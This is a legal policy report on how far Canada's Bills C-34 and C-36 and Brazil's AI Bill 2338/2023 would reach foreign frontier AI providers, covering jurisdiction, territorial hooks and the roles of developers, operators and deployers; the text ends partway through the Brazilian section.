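# How far Canadian and Brazilian AI legislation reaches foreign frontier model providers

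## What it takes for a national law to bind a foreign AI provider

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies develop these models and offer them worldwide. In this report, a provider is a company that develops a model or an AI service and offers it to others. Canada has a sizeable developer, Toronto-based Cohere, but most of the frontier models that Canadians and Brazilians use come from the United States. If Canada or Brazil wants to regulate frontier models, it therefore has to write rules for companies whose engineers, servers and money are mostly abroad.

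As of early December 2026, neither Canada nor Brazil has enacted a general AI law. Canada's government has put forward four narrower bills (Osman, 2026, *Solomon says new laws will address Canada’s AI trust deficit*). Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is still considering a bill that would create a national framework for AI (OECD, 2026, *Bill No. 2338 of 2023*).

### Four routes from a training run to a user

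Suppose engineers in California train a model on servers in the United States, using text that crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) have gathered from sites around the world, including Canadian and Brazilian ones. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, which people need other software to chat with. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan for Brazil's electoral court ahead of that year's general election, distinguishes the model, which does the predicting, from the system, which is the model plus an interface, safety filters, monitoring, storage and billing. This distinction matters because a law that puts duties on whoever supplies an AI "system" may not cover a company that supplied only the model inside it.

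A provider reaches users most directly through its own app. When a woman in São Paulo asks ChatGPT a question on her phone, servers under OpenAI's control answer it. She is in Brazil, the provider acts from abroad, and no intermediary has any say over the model. Payment can also go directly to the foreign provider. In January 2026, OpenAI billed a Brazilian federal deputy 20 US dollars for a month of ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI, 2026). The invoice gives the customer's address in Brasília, lists the seller as OpenAI OpCo, LLC, in San Francisco, and names no Brazilian firm.

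With API access, a local business sits between the provider and the user. The business pays to connect its software to the provider's servers and builds its own product on the provider's system, as a bank in Toronto might do to offer a customer-service assistant. This makes the business a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or builds one into its own product. When a customer in Toronto types a question, the bank's software adds instructions and sends both to the provider's servers, which produce an answer that the bank shows under its own name. A consultancy can be a further intermediary. KPMG Canada, for example, now takes OpenAI's technology to clients as a certified partner, according to Digital Journal's *KPMG Canada becomes an OpenAI Elite Partner* (2026).

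OpenAI told the Brazilian electoral court that apps built on its API, such as the bank's assistant, fall outside the main scope of its plan because they do not run on its infrastructure and it cannot control what other developers add or change. On this view, those developers carry the court's obligations. OpenAI had an obvious interest in taking this position, and its claim about infrastructure is only half right, since the model still answers every request on OpenAI's servers. But it has a point about control. OpenAI can see incoming requests and cut off a customer's access, but it did not design the assistant and may not know what the bank uses it for.

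A developer that sells through a cloud reseller is further removed from the model's users. The developer licenses its model to a cloud company, which runs a copy in its own data centres (possibly in Montréal or São Paulo) and sells access under its own contracts. The developer trained the model and signed the licensing agreement in the United States. It may have no contract with anyone in Canada or Brazil, and depending on the arrangement, it may never receive the users' questions.

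The last route is downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, as Meta did with its Llama models, so that anyone can run it. A programmer in Toronto might copy the model to a computer in her office and build a chatbot on it. The developer's only act was to upload the file once, from abroad. The developer receives no questions or payments, cannot see who uses the model, and cannot take the copy back.

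### Making rules, hearing cases, compelling obedience

Lawyers divide a state's authority over people and companies into three kinds of jurisdiction. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) describes the version in the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of US foreign relations law. It explains that the three kinds are distinguished because different rules govern each.

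Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Canada used this authority to enact its privacy statutes. In May 2026 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a San Francisco company, had broken those statutes when it developed and ran the models behind ChatGPT. According to Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings and Guidance on OpenAI Privacy Compliance*, the federal statute applies outside Canada where there is a "real and substantial connection" to the country, and the regulators found such a connection.

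International law similarly requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate. Conduct on the state's territory usually provides that connection. On the American view, conduct elsewhere also provides it if it has a substantial effect in the state, which is the more useful ground for a country whose residents use a service that runs abroad. This standard is generous, and even *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024), an article about the limits that self-determination places on such lawmaking, accepts that few international lawyers dispute states' broad authority to extend their laws beyond their borders. The disagreement is over weak connections. Ryngaert doubts that every territorial link is enough, citing a foreign payment that passes through an American bank only because it is in dollars. One page that a crawler copied from a server in Toronto might raise the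 same doubt, but a subscription service with many Canadian users would not.

Jurisdiction to adjudicate is a state's authority to bring someone before its courts or tribunals. Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario over the use of their articles in training. OpenAI replied, as Karadeglija (2025) reported, that it was not in Ontario, did no business there, and had done the crawling and training elsewhere. Late in 2025 an Ontario judge let the case proceed against six OpenAI companies and dismissed it against four, and OpenAI appealed. As Sookman (2025) stresses in a commentary on the ruling, the judge did not decide whether Canada's Copyright Act covers the copying. An Ontario court could therefore have jurisdiction over OpenAI even if the Act does not cover what the company did. These stages are easy to confuse because courts apply variants of the "real and substantial connection"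 test at several of them, but a court's answer at one stage does not settle another.

Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance or punish noncompliance, and it is mostly limited to a state's own territory. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a guide for judges, gives the example that the United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if it had jurisdiction to make the rule and hear the case. A state's officers also may not investigate or arrest people in another state without that state's consent. A Canadian court can therefore order the seizure of a provider's bank account in Toronto, but it cannot send a bailiff to a data centre in Texas.

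This is why a state may have jurisdiction to make a rule but not to enforce it. A legislature makes a rule at home, and the rule does not intrude on another state's territory until someone tries to enforce it there. Seizing property or arresting a person is an act of force, and states do not share that power over their territory. Oliver Wendell Holmes allowed for this gap in a 1911 US Supreme Court opinion, quoted in the guide, which said that a state may punish someone who causes harm in it from outside "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power."

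If a foreign company has no office, account or other asset that a regulator can act on, the regulator has to rely on the company's cooperation, on a court in the company's own country to enforce the judgment, or on making local firms stop carrying the service or handling its payments. The Canadian privacy regulators got OpenAI's cooperation. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, the commissioner calls the complaint well founded and "conditionally resolved", because OpenAI had made changes and agreed to make more. The case therefore doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

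### The words that tie a company to a country

A territorial hook is the part of a law that makes it apply to a company by connecting the company's conduct to the country. Five types are common, and a statute often combines several.

Establishment is the oldest basis for applying the law and the easiest to prove. The law applies to companies with an office, branch or subsidiary in the country. These companies tend to have staff and money there too, which helps with enforcement. A provider can avoid being covered on this basis by serving the country from abroad. Establishment can also be difficult to rely on when the local company only sells advertising or advises business customers, while a foreign affiliate runs the service and signs the contracts with users.

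Placing a product on the market means supplying it in a territory for the first time. The concept suits physical goods, which arrive on a specific date. It fits less well for a model that stays on a server in another country and is updated every few weeks. Drafters have to specify whether remote access counts as supply and whether a new version counts as a new product. The EU's AI Act still relies on this concept to cover foreign model developers.

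"Making available" is broader because it covers any supply for distribution or use, not only the first. Some laws go further and apply whenever local users can reach the service. A Brazilian law worded this way would cover a provider that has never sought Brazilian users, until it blocks them.

A law can also apply based on where people use the system's output. Suppose a Toronto employer sends job applications to a contractor in Chicago, who runs them through a model and returns a ranking. No one in Canada has operated the AI system, but the ranking determines who gets an interview in Toronto. A law based on where output is used covers this case, and companies cannot avoid it by moving their computers to another country. Its weakness is that a developer often cannot know where its system's output will be used.

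Finally, a law can apply because a company processes data about people in the country. Scassa's *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* lists the facts that connected OpenAI to Canada in the privacy investigation: it offered free and paid services there, treated its terms as applying to Canadian users, moved personal information between the two countries, and used Canadians' information to develop its models. The last of these concerns training, which takes place before any sale. More than 99 per cent of the material for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible sources, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), and the regulators judged that OpenAI had collected too much of it. A privacy law can govern what a developer does with personal information,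 but it offers little basis for requiring other things, such as tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

The table shows whether each of these hooks, in its usual wording, would reach the model's foreign developer under each of the four routes. It leaves out the local business or reseller in between, which will normally be subject to local law anyway. A statute can change almost any of these answers through its definitions.

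| Hook | Provider's own app | API through a local business | Cloud reseller | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment in the country | Only if it has a local office or company | Only if it has a local office or company | Only if it has a local office or company | Only if it has a local office or company |
| Placing on the market | Yes | If the law covers models as well as finished products | If supply through a reseller counts | Uncertain for a free upload abroad |
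| Making available to local users | Yes | If supply to a business counts | If supply through a reseller counts | Yes, if being reachable is enough |
| Use of output in the country | Yes | Yes, if the law covers models | Yes, if the law covers models | On paper, if the law covers models |
| Processing of local people's data | Yes | Yes, for training data and requests | For training data; for requests only if it receives them | For training data only |

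The own-app column shows the easiest case for binding a foreign provider, and the one people debating foreign AI companies tend to have in mind. In the columns to its right, more depends on whether the drafters considered models at all. Open weights are the hardest case because, even where the law's wording covers the developer, the developer has no customer records to hand over and no service to switch off. A regulator worried about the programmer's chatbot in Toronto would do better to start with the programmer than with the model's developer.

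### Two markets, and who has an office in them

Brazil is a very large market for these companies. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced that Brazil was among ChatGPT's three biggest markets by weekly users, that its users there had nearly doubled in a year, and that they sent about 215 million messages a day, or roughly one per inhabitant. Nubank (2025), a Brazilian digital bank that bundled ChatGPT subscriptions with its accounts, had earlier put monthly users there at 50 million. OpenAI also ranks Brazil second by number of developers using its API, so the route through local businesses is significant there. The company has also earned advertising revenue in Brazil since August 2026, as PPC Land's *OpenAI gains 2 Latin American markets for ChatGPT ads reaching 9 total* describes.

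Canada is a smaller market, and its users are harder to separate from those of the United States. Muppidi's *OpenAI's International Conundrum* cites a Sensor Tower estimate that nearly 90 per cent of ChatGPT's users live outside those two countries. ChatGPT had almost 900 million weekly users at the time, which leaves a little over 90 million in the two countries combined. If Canadians use ChatGPT about as much as Americans do, roughly ten million of those users are in Canada, but this is only an estimate based on population. Business use has room to grow. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in June 2026 that only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses use AI.

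Local presence varies by company. Google and Meta have had subsidiaries in both countries for years, largely to sell advertising. OpenAI formally opened its Brazilian business on 17 August 2026 with a team in São Paulo, while Anthropic had no local operation and sold through partners, according to *OpenAI lays groundwork to compete in Brazil* (Braun, 2026). A local office does not determine which legal entity is the provider. One day before the opening, OpenAI had submitted its plan to the electoral court under the name OpenAI OpCo, LLC, with its San Francisco address.

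OpenAI has kept more distance in Canada. When news publishers sued it in November 2024, one of its objections was that it had no physical presence in the country (Stephens, *No Surprise*). A year later its global affairs chief spoke of "potential offices" and data centres there (Decoder, 2025). In September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic signed the federal government's non-binding framework for data centres (Nichols, *OpenAI, Anthropic sign on to Canada’s new data centre framework*, 2026). Later that month the OpenAI executive George Osborne called Canada an obvious place to look for a site but said the company had not made a decision (BetaKit, *OpenAI managing director says Canada an “obvious place” for data centre*, 2026). If OpenAI built and owned a data centre in Canada, a Canadian court could seize it.

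## What Canadian bills would cover

Canada's only attempt so far at a general AI law was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended before either chamber had passed it. The Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) would have placed most of AIDA's duties on people who designed, developed or supplied AI systems "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce".

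That phrase comes from the constitution, which gives the provinces power over "property and civil rights", including most contracts, consumer dealings and local business. Parliament has power over trade and commerce, but courts have long read that power narrowly, so that it covers mainly trade across provincial or national borders. A federal law on making and selling a product is therefore safer from challenge if it covers only cross-border trade. The Act also created offences for causing serious harm with an AI system, which had no such limit because Parliament can make criminal law for the whole country.

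As a test of territorial reach, the phrase would have covered foreign companies more surely than local ones. A Californian company selling model access to a Toronto bank is plainly trading internationally, but a Winnipeg firm that built a system only for customers in Manitoba might have fallen outside the Act. The Act also covered design and development, which would have made it easier to reach a developer that supplied Canada through a reseller. But the phrase does not mention Canada, and a Californian company with a customer in France is also engaged in international trade. A court would therefore have had to decide how close a connection to Canada the Act required.

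The present government has given up on a general AI law and is regulating particular harms instead. On 10 June 2026 Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Its main part would enact a Digital Safety Act, which is mostly about social media but has separate rules for chatbots. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the blogger arcanistzed traces much of the chatbot part to the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after which federal officials met OpenAI and the company promised stricter criteria for referring users to the police. This section relies on the bill's first-reading text, which the House has not yet amended.

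### Five conditions for a "chatbot service"

The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service as an artificial intelligence system that meets five conditions. The first is that it communicates over the Internet, which excludes a model running entirely on someone's own laptop. This condition probably also has a constitutional purpose. The bill's definition of a social media service refers to "interprovincial or international online communication", and Parliament has firmer authority over communications that cross provincial borders than over local business.

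The second condition, which sets the territorial reach, is that people must be able to use the system on a website or through an application that is "publicly accessible in Canada". This is the broadest kind of "making available" rule, so a California start-up that offers a free chatbot worldwide would meet the condition until it blocked Canadian users.

The word "publicly" will cause more argument than "accessible". A tool that a company offers only to its own staff is not open to the public, while a subscription service that anyone may join almost certainly is. A chatbot behind a customer login falls between the two, and the bill has no clause to settle the matter. For social media, section 10 defines communicating to the public as reaching a potentially unlimited number of users whom the sender has not chosen, but the bill has no equivalent for chatbots. Section 11 exempts the private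 messaging features of social media and online services but not chatbots, so a provider could not take its chatbot outside the Act by placing it inside a messaging app.

Two of the remaining conditions describe the technology. The system must use a natural-language interface to give "adaptive, human-like responses" in a conversational format, and neither its developer nor its operator may have fully predetermined its output. Scripted bots that offer a menu of fixed answers do not meet the second condition, and an image generator with no chat window probably does not meet the first. Every assistant built on a current language model meets both.

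The other condition, which is the most unusual, is that the system must be capable of being used, over multiple interactions or sessions, to simulate "a sustained human-like relationship" with a user. The bill gives friendship, intimacy and therapeutic support as examples. The condition depends on what the system can do, whatever its maker built it for, so it isn't limited to companion apps, which provide artificial friends or partners. An assistant marketed for spreadsheets and email meets it if a user can keep returning to the assistant as a friend. arcanistzed reaches the same view and expects the definition to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as the companion service Character.AI.

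A provider might try to avoid the chatbot rules by training its assistant to refuse such conversations. It would then have to show that the assistant was incapable of them, which is hard when users keep finding ways around a model's training. If it succeeded, the service would fall outside all of those rules, including the duty to help users who talk about suicide, even though people might still confide in it.

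Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* points out that the bill does not separately define "artificial intelligence system." This hardly matters for ChatGPT, but it matters more when several companies contribute to one product, because the bill does not specify whether the "system" is the whole product or only some of its parts.

### Thresholds, exclusions and the "operator"

Section 7 would apply the main duties only to "regulated" chatbot services. A service that met the five conditions could become regulated in two ways. The federal cabinet, which the bill calls the Governor in Council, would set a "significant number of users" by regulation, and every service with at least that many users would be regulated. Cabinet could also designate a smaller service by name if satisfied that it posed a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada.

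The bill doesn't give a figure for the user threshold. It would allow different thresholds for different types of chatbot, and it leaves the method of counting to cabinet. Section 7 also doesn't specify that the users must be in Canada. A foreign service with a small Canadian following would be covered only if the threshold were based on worldwide users. Section 9 would require anyone who operates a chatbot service, including a foreign company below the threshold, to supply information about its user numbers when the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, asked for it.

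Cabinet could also narrow the definition under section 2(7), which would let it exclude an AI system that "exclusively serves" a purpose listed in regulations. Customer service and tax preparation are plausible candidates. A general assistant could not be excluded this way because it does not serve any one purpose exclusively.

The duties would fall on the "operator", whom the bill defines as a person that "through any means, operates a regulated service". Persons include corporations, partnerships and other organisations, and the definition does not require residence or establishment in Canada, so a foreign company can be an operator. It would not have to appoint a representative in Canada. The bill leaves the meaning of "operates" open. Mehta (2026) writes in *Who controls the chatbot?* that what counts as operating a service under the bill depends on how the service is built.

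An operator would have to take adequate measures against seven kinds of harmful content, including content that incites violence and content that induces a child to self-harm. It would also have to reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, manipulates users into an emotional attachment that isolates them, or encourages suicide or serious violence. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to end the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The operator would have to let users flag problems, give them a contact person and include any child-protection features the regulations required. It would also have to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish most of it. The plan would have to describe any criteria the operator uses for alerting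 the police, but the bill would not require such alerts. Penalties for violations would depend on worldwide revenue.

### Four cases

The table applies the five conditions to four ways in which a foreign model might exist or come into use.

| Condition | ChatGPT's app | Canadian bank's assistant on a foreign API | Downloaded Llama weights | Model used only inside a foreign laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
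| Communicates over the Internet | Yes | Yes | Not the file itself | Perhaps |
| Publicly accessible in Canada by website or app | Yes | Probably, even behind a customer login | Only if someone puts a chatbot online | No |
| Human-like conversation | Yes | Yes | Only with added software | Perhaps |
| Can simulate a sustained relationship | Yes | Doubtful if the bank restricts it to banking | Depends on what someone builds | Perhaps |
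| Output not fully predetermined | Yes | Yes | Yes, once running | Yes |
| Likely operator | OpenAI | The bank | Whoever runs the chatbot | None |

The drafters had ChatGPT in mind. OpenAI is the operator because it runs the service, and its location in San Francisco doesn't affect whether the bill applies. If ChatGPT has roughly ten million Canadian users, which seems likely from its overall user numbers, it would pass any threshold cabinet could reasonably call "significant".

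It is harder to say whether the bill would cover the bank's assistant. The assistant answers mortgage questions in fluent English or French, and the model behind it could certainly play the part of a friend, but the bill's test applies to the system that the public can use. If the bank's instructions and filters keep the assistant to banking, and it declines to discuss a customer's loneliness, the bank has a good argument that nobody could use it to simulate a relationship. That argument fails if a customer can easily get the assistant to simulate one. The bank might also benefit from an exclusion for customer service, if cabinet made one.

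If the assistant does qualify and has enough users, the more natural reading is that the bank is the operator, since it designs the assistant and offers it under its own name. The duties also fit the bank better. It deals with the customers, so it can provide user guidelines on the service, a button for flagging bad answers and a contact person, which a provider behind an API cannot. The foreign provider is arguably an operator too, because its servers generate every answer, it can cut the bank off, and "through any means" is broad language. A court could still find that the two companies operate one service together.

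If a Toronto start-up sells a companion app, such as an artificial girlfriend, that runs on an American company's model, the app clearly meets the relationship condition, and cabinet could designate it even with few users. The start-up would then be responsible for keeping the chatbot from manipulating people. It could change the app's instructions and add filters, but it could not retrain the model. It would have to seek the American company's help through its contract, and a small customer has little bargaining power.

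Publishing Llama weights would not make Meta the operator of a chatbot service, because the weights on their own do not hold conversations or communicate over the Internet. A programmer in Toronto who downloads the weights and runs them on her own machine for herself is not offering a public service either. If she puts a chatbot that uses them on a public website, she becomes its operator, though the full duties would apply only if she reached the threshold or cabinet designated her site. Meta would still be the operator of any chatbot of its own that Canadians could reach, even if it ran on the same weights as hers.

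A model that stays inside the developer's laboratory does not meet the second condition, however capable it is, because no website or app makes it available to Canadians. The bill also has no rules on how a developer tests, secures or uses a model before release. The lapsed Act covered development, so it might have applied to such a model, but the developer would have argued that research on its own premises is not trade.

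### Does the bill leave models alone?

As these cases suggest, Bill C-34 would place its main duties on companies that operate services, not on those that develop models. The word "developer" appears in the Digital Safety Act only in the condition about predetermined output, alongside "the person that operates the system". The drafters evidently knew that these could be different companies, and they gave the duties to the operator. The bill also has no counterpart to the transparency rules for frontier models that California and New York have enacted. Sookman (2026) writes in a commentary that the bill "does include" some measures of this kind, but its text contains none, and "does include" may be a slip for "does not include".

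The distinction is harder to maintain where one company is both developer and operator. OpenAI would have to keep ChatGPT from claiming to be human, and a label on the screen would not fully meet that duty if the model insisted that it was a person. arcanistzed argues that further training of the model prevents this more reliably than instructions or filters do. If the Commission found OpenAI's measures inadequate, it might not explicitly order retraining, but retraining could be the only way to satisfy it. The same duty would lead OpenAI to change its model and the Toronto start-up to change its instructions.

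The bill would also open some of a developer's safety research to inspection. An operator's safety plan would have to summarise any research it had carried out or commissioned on harmful content and behaviour by its chatbot. This would include the behaviours listed in the bill and others that pose a risk of significant psychological or physical harm. Trade secrets could be left out of the published version. Section 80 would go further by letting an inspector demand documents from "any person" who has them, if the inspector considers them necessary for checking compliance. An inspector examining a bank's assistant could therefore demand test results from the foreign model developer, even though the developer had no duties for the assistant. A developer with no presence in Canada might not comply.

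As well as hurtful speech, the bill's content rules cover terrorism content, which includes offering someone training, skills or expertise so that they can commit an act of terrorism. An operator would have to reduce the risk of its chatbot giving that kind of help. Frontier developers already test for a similar risk when they check whether a model would help someone build a weapon. But the duty begins only when the public can use the service. It would not apply to the theft of a model's weights or to an accident with a model under development.

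The bill would affect models only through services that the public can reach, and most strongly when the developer runs the service itself. This is a sensible way to address concerns about teenagers confiding in chatbots, but a poor way to prevent misuse of the most capable models. Developers that publish open weights give up all later control over their models, and they would have the fewest obligations under the bill.

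### A brittle definition, and regulations to come

arcanistzed calls the definition "too brittle" because it describes a particular kind of product. The examples are toys and small robots that talk to children. A child can become attached to a talking bear at least as easily as to a website, but the bear is neither a website nor an application, and it is unclear whether an app that parents use to set it up would be enough. The blogger would replace "chatbot service" with a category for public AI systems of every kind, including those in cars, headsets and smart speakers. The Commission would also have to consider how far an operator controls the underlying model when judging whether its measures were adequate. For social media the bill already lists factors of this sort, such as the operator's size and technical capacity. The chatbot duties have no such list.

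The usual defence of thin legislation is that regulations can fill in the details and keep up with the technology. Sookman writes that some people will see delegation as the most flexible way to handle a fast-moving field, while others will see it as officials taking over choices that belong to Parliament. Flexibility is appealing here because a user threshold that Parliament fixed in 2026 could be out of date by 2028. Miller has called chatbots an "evolving playing field", and the bill would let the Commission specify new types of harmful behaviour without returning to Parliament.

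But this defence does not answer the objection about brittleness. Regulations could set the threshold, add to the duties and exclude systems with a listed purpose, but they could not remove any of the five conditions. If people switch from typing into chat windows to talking to devices, cabinet would have no power to update the definition of "chatbot service".

The bill's third category, "online services", could cover some AI products that are neither social media nor chatbots. It includes any other website or application that lets users interact with it, so the talking bear would qualify only if it had a website or an app. Cabinet could regulate a type of online service, perhaps image generators, after the Commission had studied it and found a significant risk of harm to children in Canada. The operators would then have to protect children and publish safety plans, but they would not have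 the chatbot duties about crises and manipulation.

Foreign providers have their own reason to dislike the delegation, because they cannot yet tell what compliance would involve. The bill would require the Commission to publish its proposed regulations and hear from operators before making them. It would not require cabinet to do the same for its regulations, including those on the user threshold and the exclusions.

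### The privacy bill and organisations outside Canada

Five days after Bill C-34, the government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace the federal private-sector privacy statute with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Bill C-36 contains no successor to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but it could apply to an earlier stage of a model's development than Bill C-34 would, because it would cover personal information used in training.

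The main clause of Bill C-36 would apply to "every organization" for personal information it collects, uses or discloses in the course of commercial activities, according to Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). It does not require the organisation to be in Canada. Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026) finds no material change on this point from the current statute, which regulators already apply to foreign companies with a real and substantial connection to Canada.

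The new wording is in section 6(2), which begins "for greater certainty" and confirms that the Act applies to personal information that an organisation collects, uses or discloses "interprovincially or internationally". The federal drafters have again tied a law to cross-border activity, this time involving data rather than trade. A company in San Francisco that collects a conversation from a user in Calgary is collecting information internationally. The current statute has no equivalent wording, so the clause would give a regulator explicit text to cite.

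It is uncertain how much section 6(2) would add. *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026), on the law blog privacylawyer.ca, notes that the section does not mention commercial activity and questions whether it would cover a Nova Scotia non-profit that merely stores data in Ontario. It suggests that the drafters were probably thinking of data transferred from Europe, whose privacy regime restricts transfers to countries with weaker protection. The phrase "for greater certainty" normally introduces a clarification, so the narrower reading, in which the activity must still be commercial, seems safer. The difference would hardly affect OpenAI or Google, but it could affect a research group that publishes open weights for free and denies doing anything commercial.

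Under the bill, an organisation that decides to collect personal information and determines the purpose would be accountable for it, even if another company handles it. A "service provider" acting for that organisation would have only two direct duties, to keep the information secure and to report a breach to its client. In the bank's case, the bank would be accountable for what customers type, and the foreign model provider would be its service provider. Osler explains that if the provider used the information for its own purposes, it would become accountable under the whole Act. Training its next model on the bank's conversations would be an obvious example.

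Before sending those conversations to servers in the United States, the bank would also face new requirements to assess the privacy risks, reduce them, and ensure by contract or otherwise that the provider gave the information protection equivalent to what the Act requires of the bank. Canadian privacy rules could therefore reach a foreign provider through its customer's contract, even where the provider owed few duties directly.

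When a developer gathers web pages containing Canadians' personal information to train a model, no customer is involved in the decision to collect it. The developer would therefore be accountable whether it later sold the model through an app, gave away the weights or kept the model in its laboratory. It would still need a sufficient connection to Canada, and the Act would not cover anonymised information. The Act includes no express permission to collect publicly available personal information for training, which privacylawyer.ca describes as surprising from a government so keen on AI. Developers would have to obtain consent or find an exception, possibly "legitimate interest". To use that exception, an organisation must assess the possible harm to individuals, reduce it and conclude that its own interest outweighs the remaining harm. That argument seems more likely to succeed for published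 news than for a teenager's old forum posts.

### Where the bills stand

Bill C-34 moved quickly in the autumn. On 23 October, MPs had not yet held the second-reading debate on the bill's general principle, according to Griffin's *‘Waiting too long’* (2026). By late November, the House heritage committee was hearing witnesses. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), posted on 5 December, reports that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The committee had therefore not yet adopted any amendments. Miller told the committee he was open to changes, and because the government has a majority, he will largely decide which ones pass.

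The proposed changes that have drawn most attention would not extend or reduce the bill's reach over foreign AI providers, because none would change the five conditions or make a model's developer responsible for a service that someone else runs. Emily Laidlaw, of the University of Calgary, wants the ban on social media accounts for under-16s to wait until the Commission can examine safety plans, and the bill to list subjects that those plans must address, including addictive design. The Conservatives want a stricter definition of hate content, which would affect chatbots because hate is one of the seven kinds of harmful content. Miller has spoken of adding large gaming platforms. Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, describes a digital-rights group's requests for a more independent Commission and a rethink of age checks.

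The large American companies have so far responded politely. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on the bill quotes Google as committed to working with the government on higher safety standards, and records that Meta was still assessing the text. After the committee finishes, the bill must still pass the House and the Senate, and its provisions would take effect only on dates that cabinet chooses. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) judged in June that the changes were probably several years away, because so much depends on regulations that nobody has yet proposed.

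Bill C-36 had made less progress when the House rose for the summer. The Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) record showed no second-reading debate in July, and the bill was still at second reading in late August. It also depends on Bill C-34 to create its regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. Bill C-36 would rename that body the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission and give it responsibility for privacy, including enforcement of the new privacy law (Fasken, 2026).

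## What Brazil's AI bill would cover

While Canada's Bill C-34 would regulate whoever runs a chatbot that Canadians can use, Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is a general AI bill, with duties for companies that develop, distribute or use AI systems. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in 2023. According to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025.

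The wording translated here comes from *Complementação de Voto*, which Senator Eduardo Gomes presented on 3 December 2024. He was the bill's rapporteur, the member who drafts the text and reports on amendments. Two days later the committee adopted a slightly later version, which also included an amendment to leave the regulation of online content to separate legislation. The full Senate then reworded article 44, on a public database of high-risk systems. The 3 December wording matches later quotations from the bill in Data Privacy Brasil (2025), on the exemption for national defence, and in Batista's *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (2025), on the definition of systemic risk.

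### The words "in Brazil"

Article 1 would set "general rules of a national character" for the responsible governance of AI systems *no Brasil* (in Brazil). These are the article's only words on territorial reach. Neither the scope article nor the definitions mention companies abroad, and the chapters on governance, liability, supervision, penalties and copyright have no clause extending the law to them. None of these provisions would require a foreign company to appoint a local representative, meaning a person or firm in Brazil that receives orders for the company and answers for it.

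A foreign developer could argue that the bill does not apply to it because the bill does not expressly cover companies based elsewhere. Brazil's data protection law does, so on this argument the legislature chose to leave such a clause out of the AI bill. Article 2 refers to the "development, implementation and use" of AI in Brazil, and a model trained in Texas was not developed in Brazil. Courts also tend to interpret narrowly any law that carries penalties.

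The argument for covering foreign companies is stronger. When someone in São Paulo uses a chatbot, the system is in Brazil from the user's point of view, wherever the servers are. None of the definitions requires residence or an office in the country. The bill would tie part of the ceiling on fines to the turnover of a company's "group or conglomerate in Brazil", a phrase that makes most sense for groups with business elsewhere. And if the law covered only models trained in Brazil, its rules on general-purpose AI would apply to almost nobody. A Brazilian court would very probably apply the bill to a foreign company that offers Brazilians a chatbot. The outcome is harder to predict for a developer whose model reaches Brazil only through other companies.

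Senators seem not to have debated the bill's territorial reach. Gomes's report summarises 49 amendments, numbered 150 to 198. Going by those summaries, none would have added a territorial clause or required a local representative. One proposed duty-free zones for AI data centres, which might have brought more foreign companies' equipment into Brazil. Gomes rejected it because untaxed imports could hurt Brazilian equipment makers.

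### Developer, distributor, deployer

The bill would sort companies into three roles. A *desenvolvedor*, or developer, develops or commissions an AI system, intending to put it on the market or use it in its own service, "under its own name or brand". A *distribuidor*, or distributor, makes a system available for a third party to deploy. Both definitions apply whether or not the company charges. An *aplicador*, or deployer, uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, which includes configuring it or supplying data for its operation. The bill calls all three "agents of artificial intelligence", a term unrelated to "AI agents" meaning software that carries out tasks by itself.

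One company can hold several roles. OpenAI is the developer of ChatGPT and probably also a deployer, since it runs the service. A cloud company that sells access to a foreign model from a data centre in São Paulo would be a distributor. The bill has no separate role for an importer, so when a Brazilian customer buys directly from a company in San Francisco, no firm in Brazil would take on any of the developer's duties.

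Many duties would begin when a company puts a system on the market, which the bill defines as "initial supply or introduction to users", whether paid or free. The definition does not name a territory, so a company that launched a model in the United States in March and in Brazil in June could argue that the initial supply took place outside Brazil. A court would be unlikely to accept this argument, because it would exempt nearly every foreign product, but adding "in the Brazilian market" to the definition would have prevented it.

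### A foreign developer and a Brazilian deployer

The bill's heavier duties would apply to high-risk systems, which article 14 defines by use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, selecting students, deciding who receives essential services and helping doctors with diagnoses. A frontier model has many possible uses, so the same model could be high-risk in a recruiter's software but not in a travel agency's. The company that chooses how to use the model is usually Brazilian, rather than the foreign provider.

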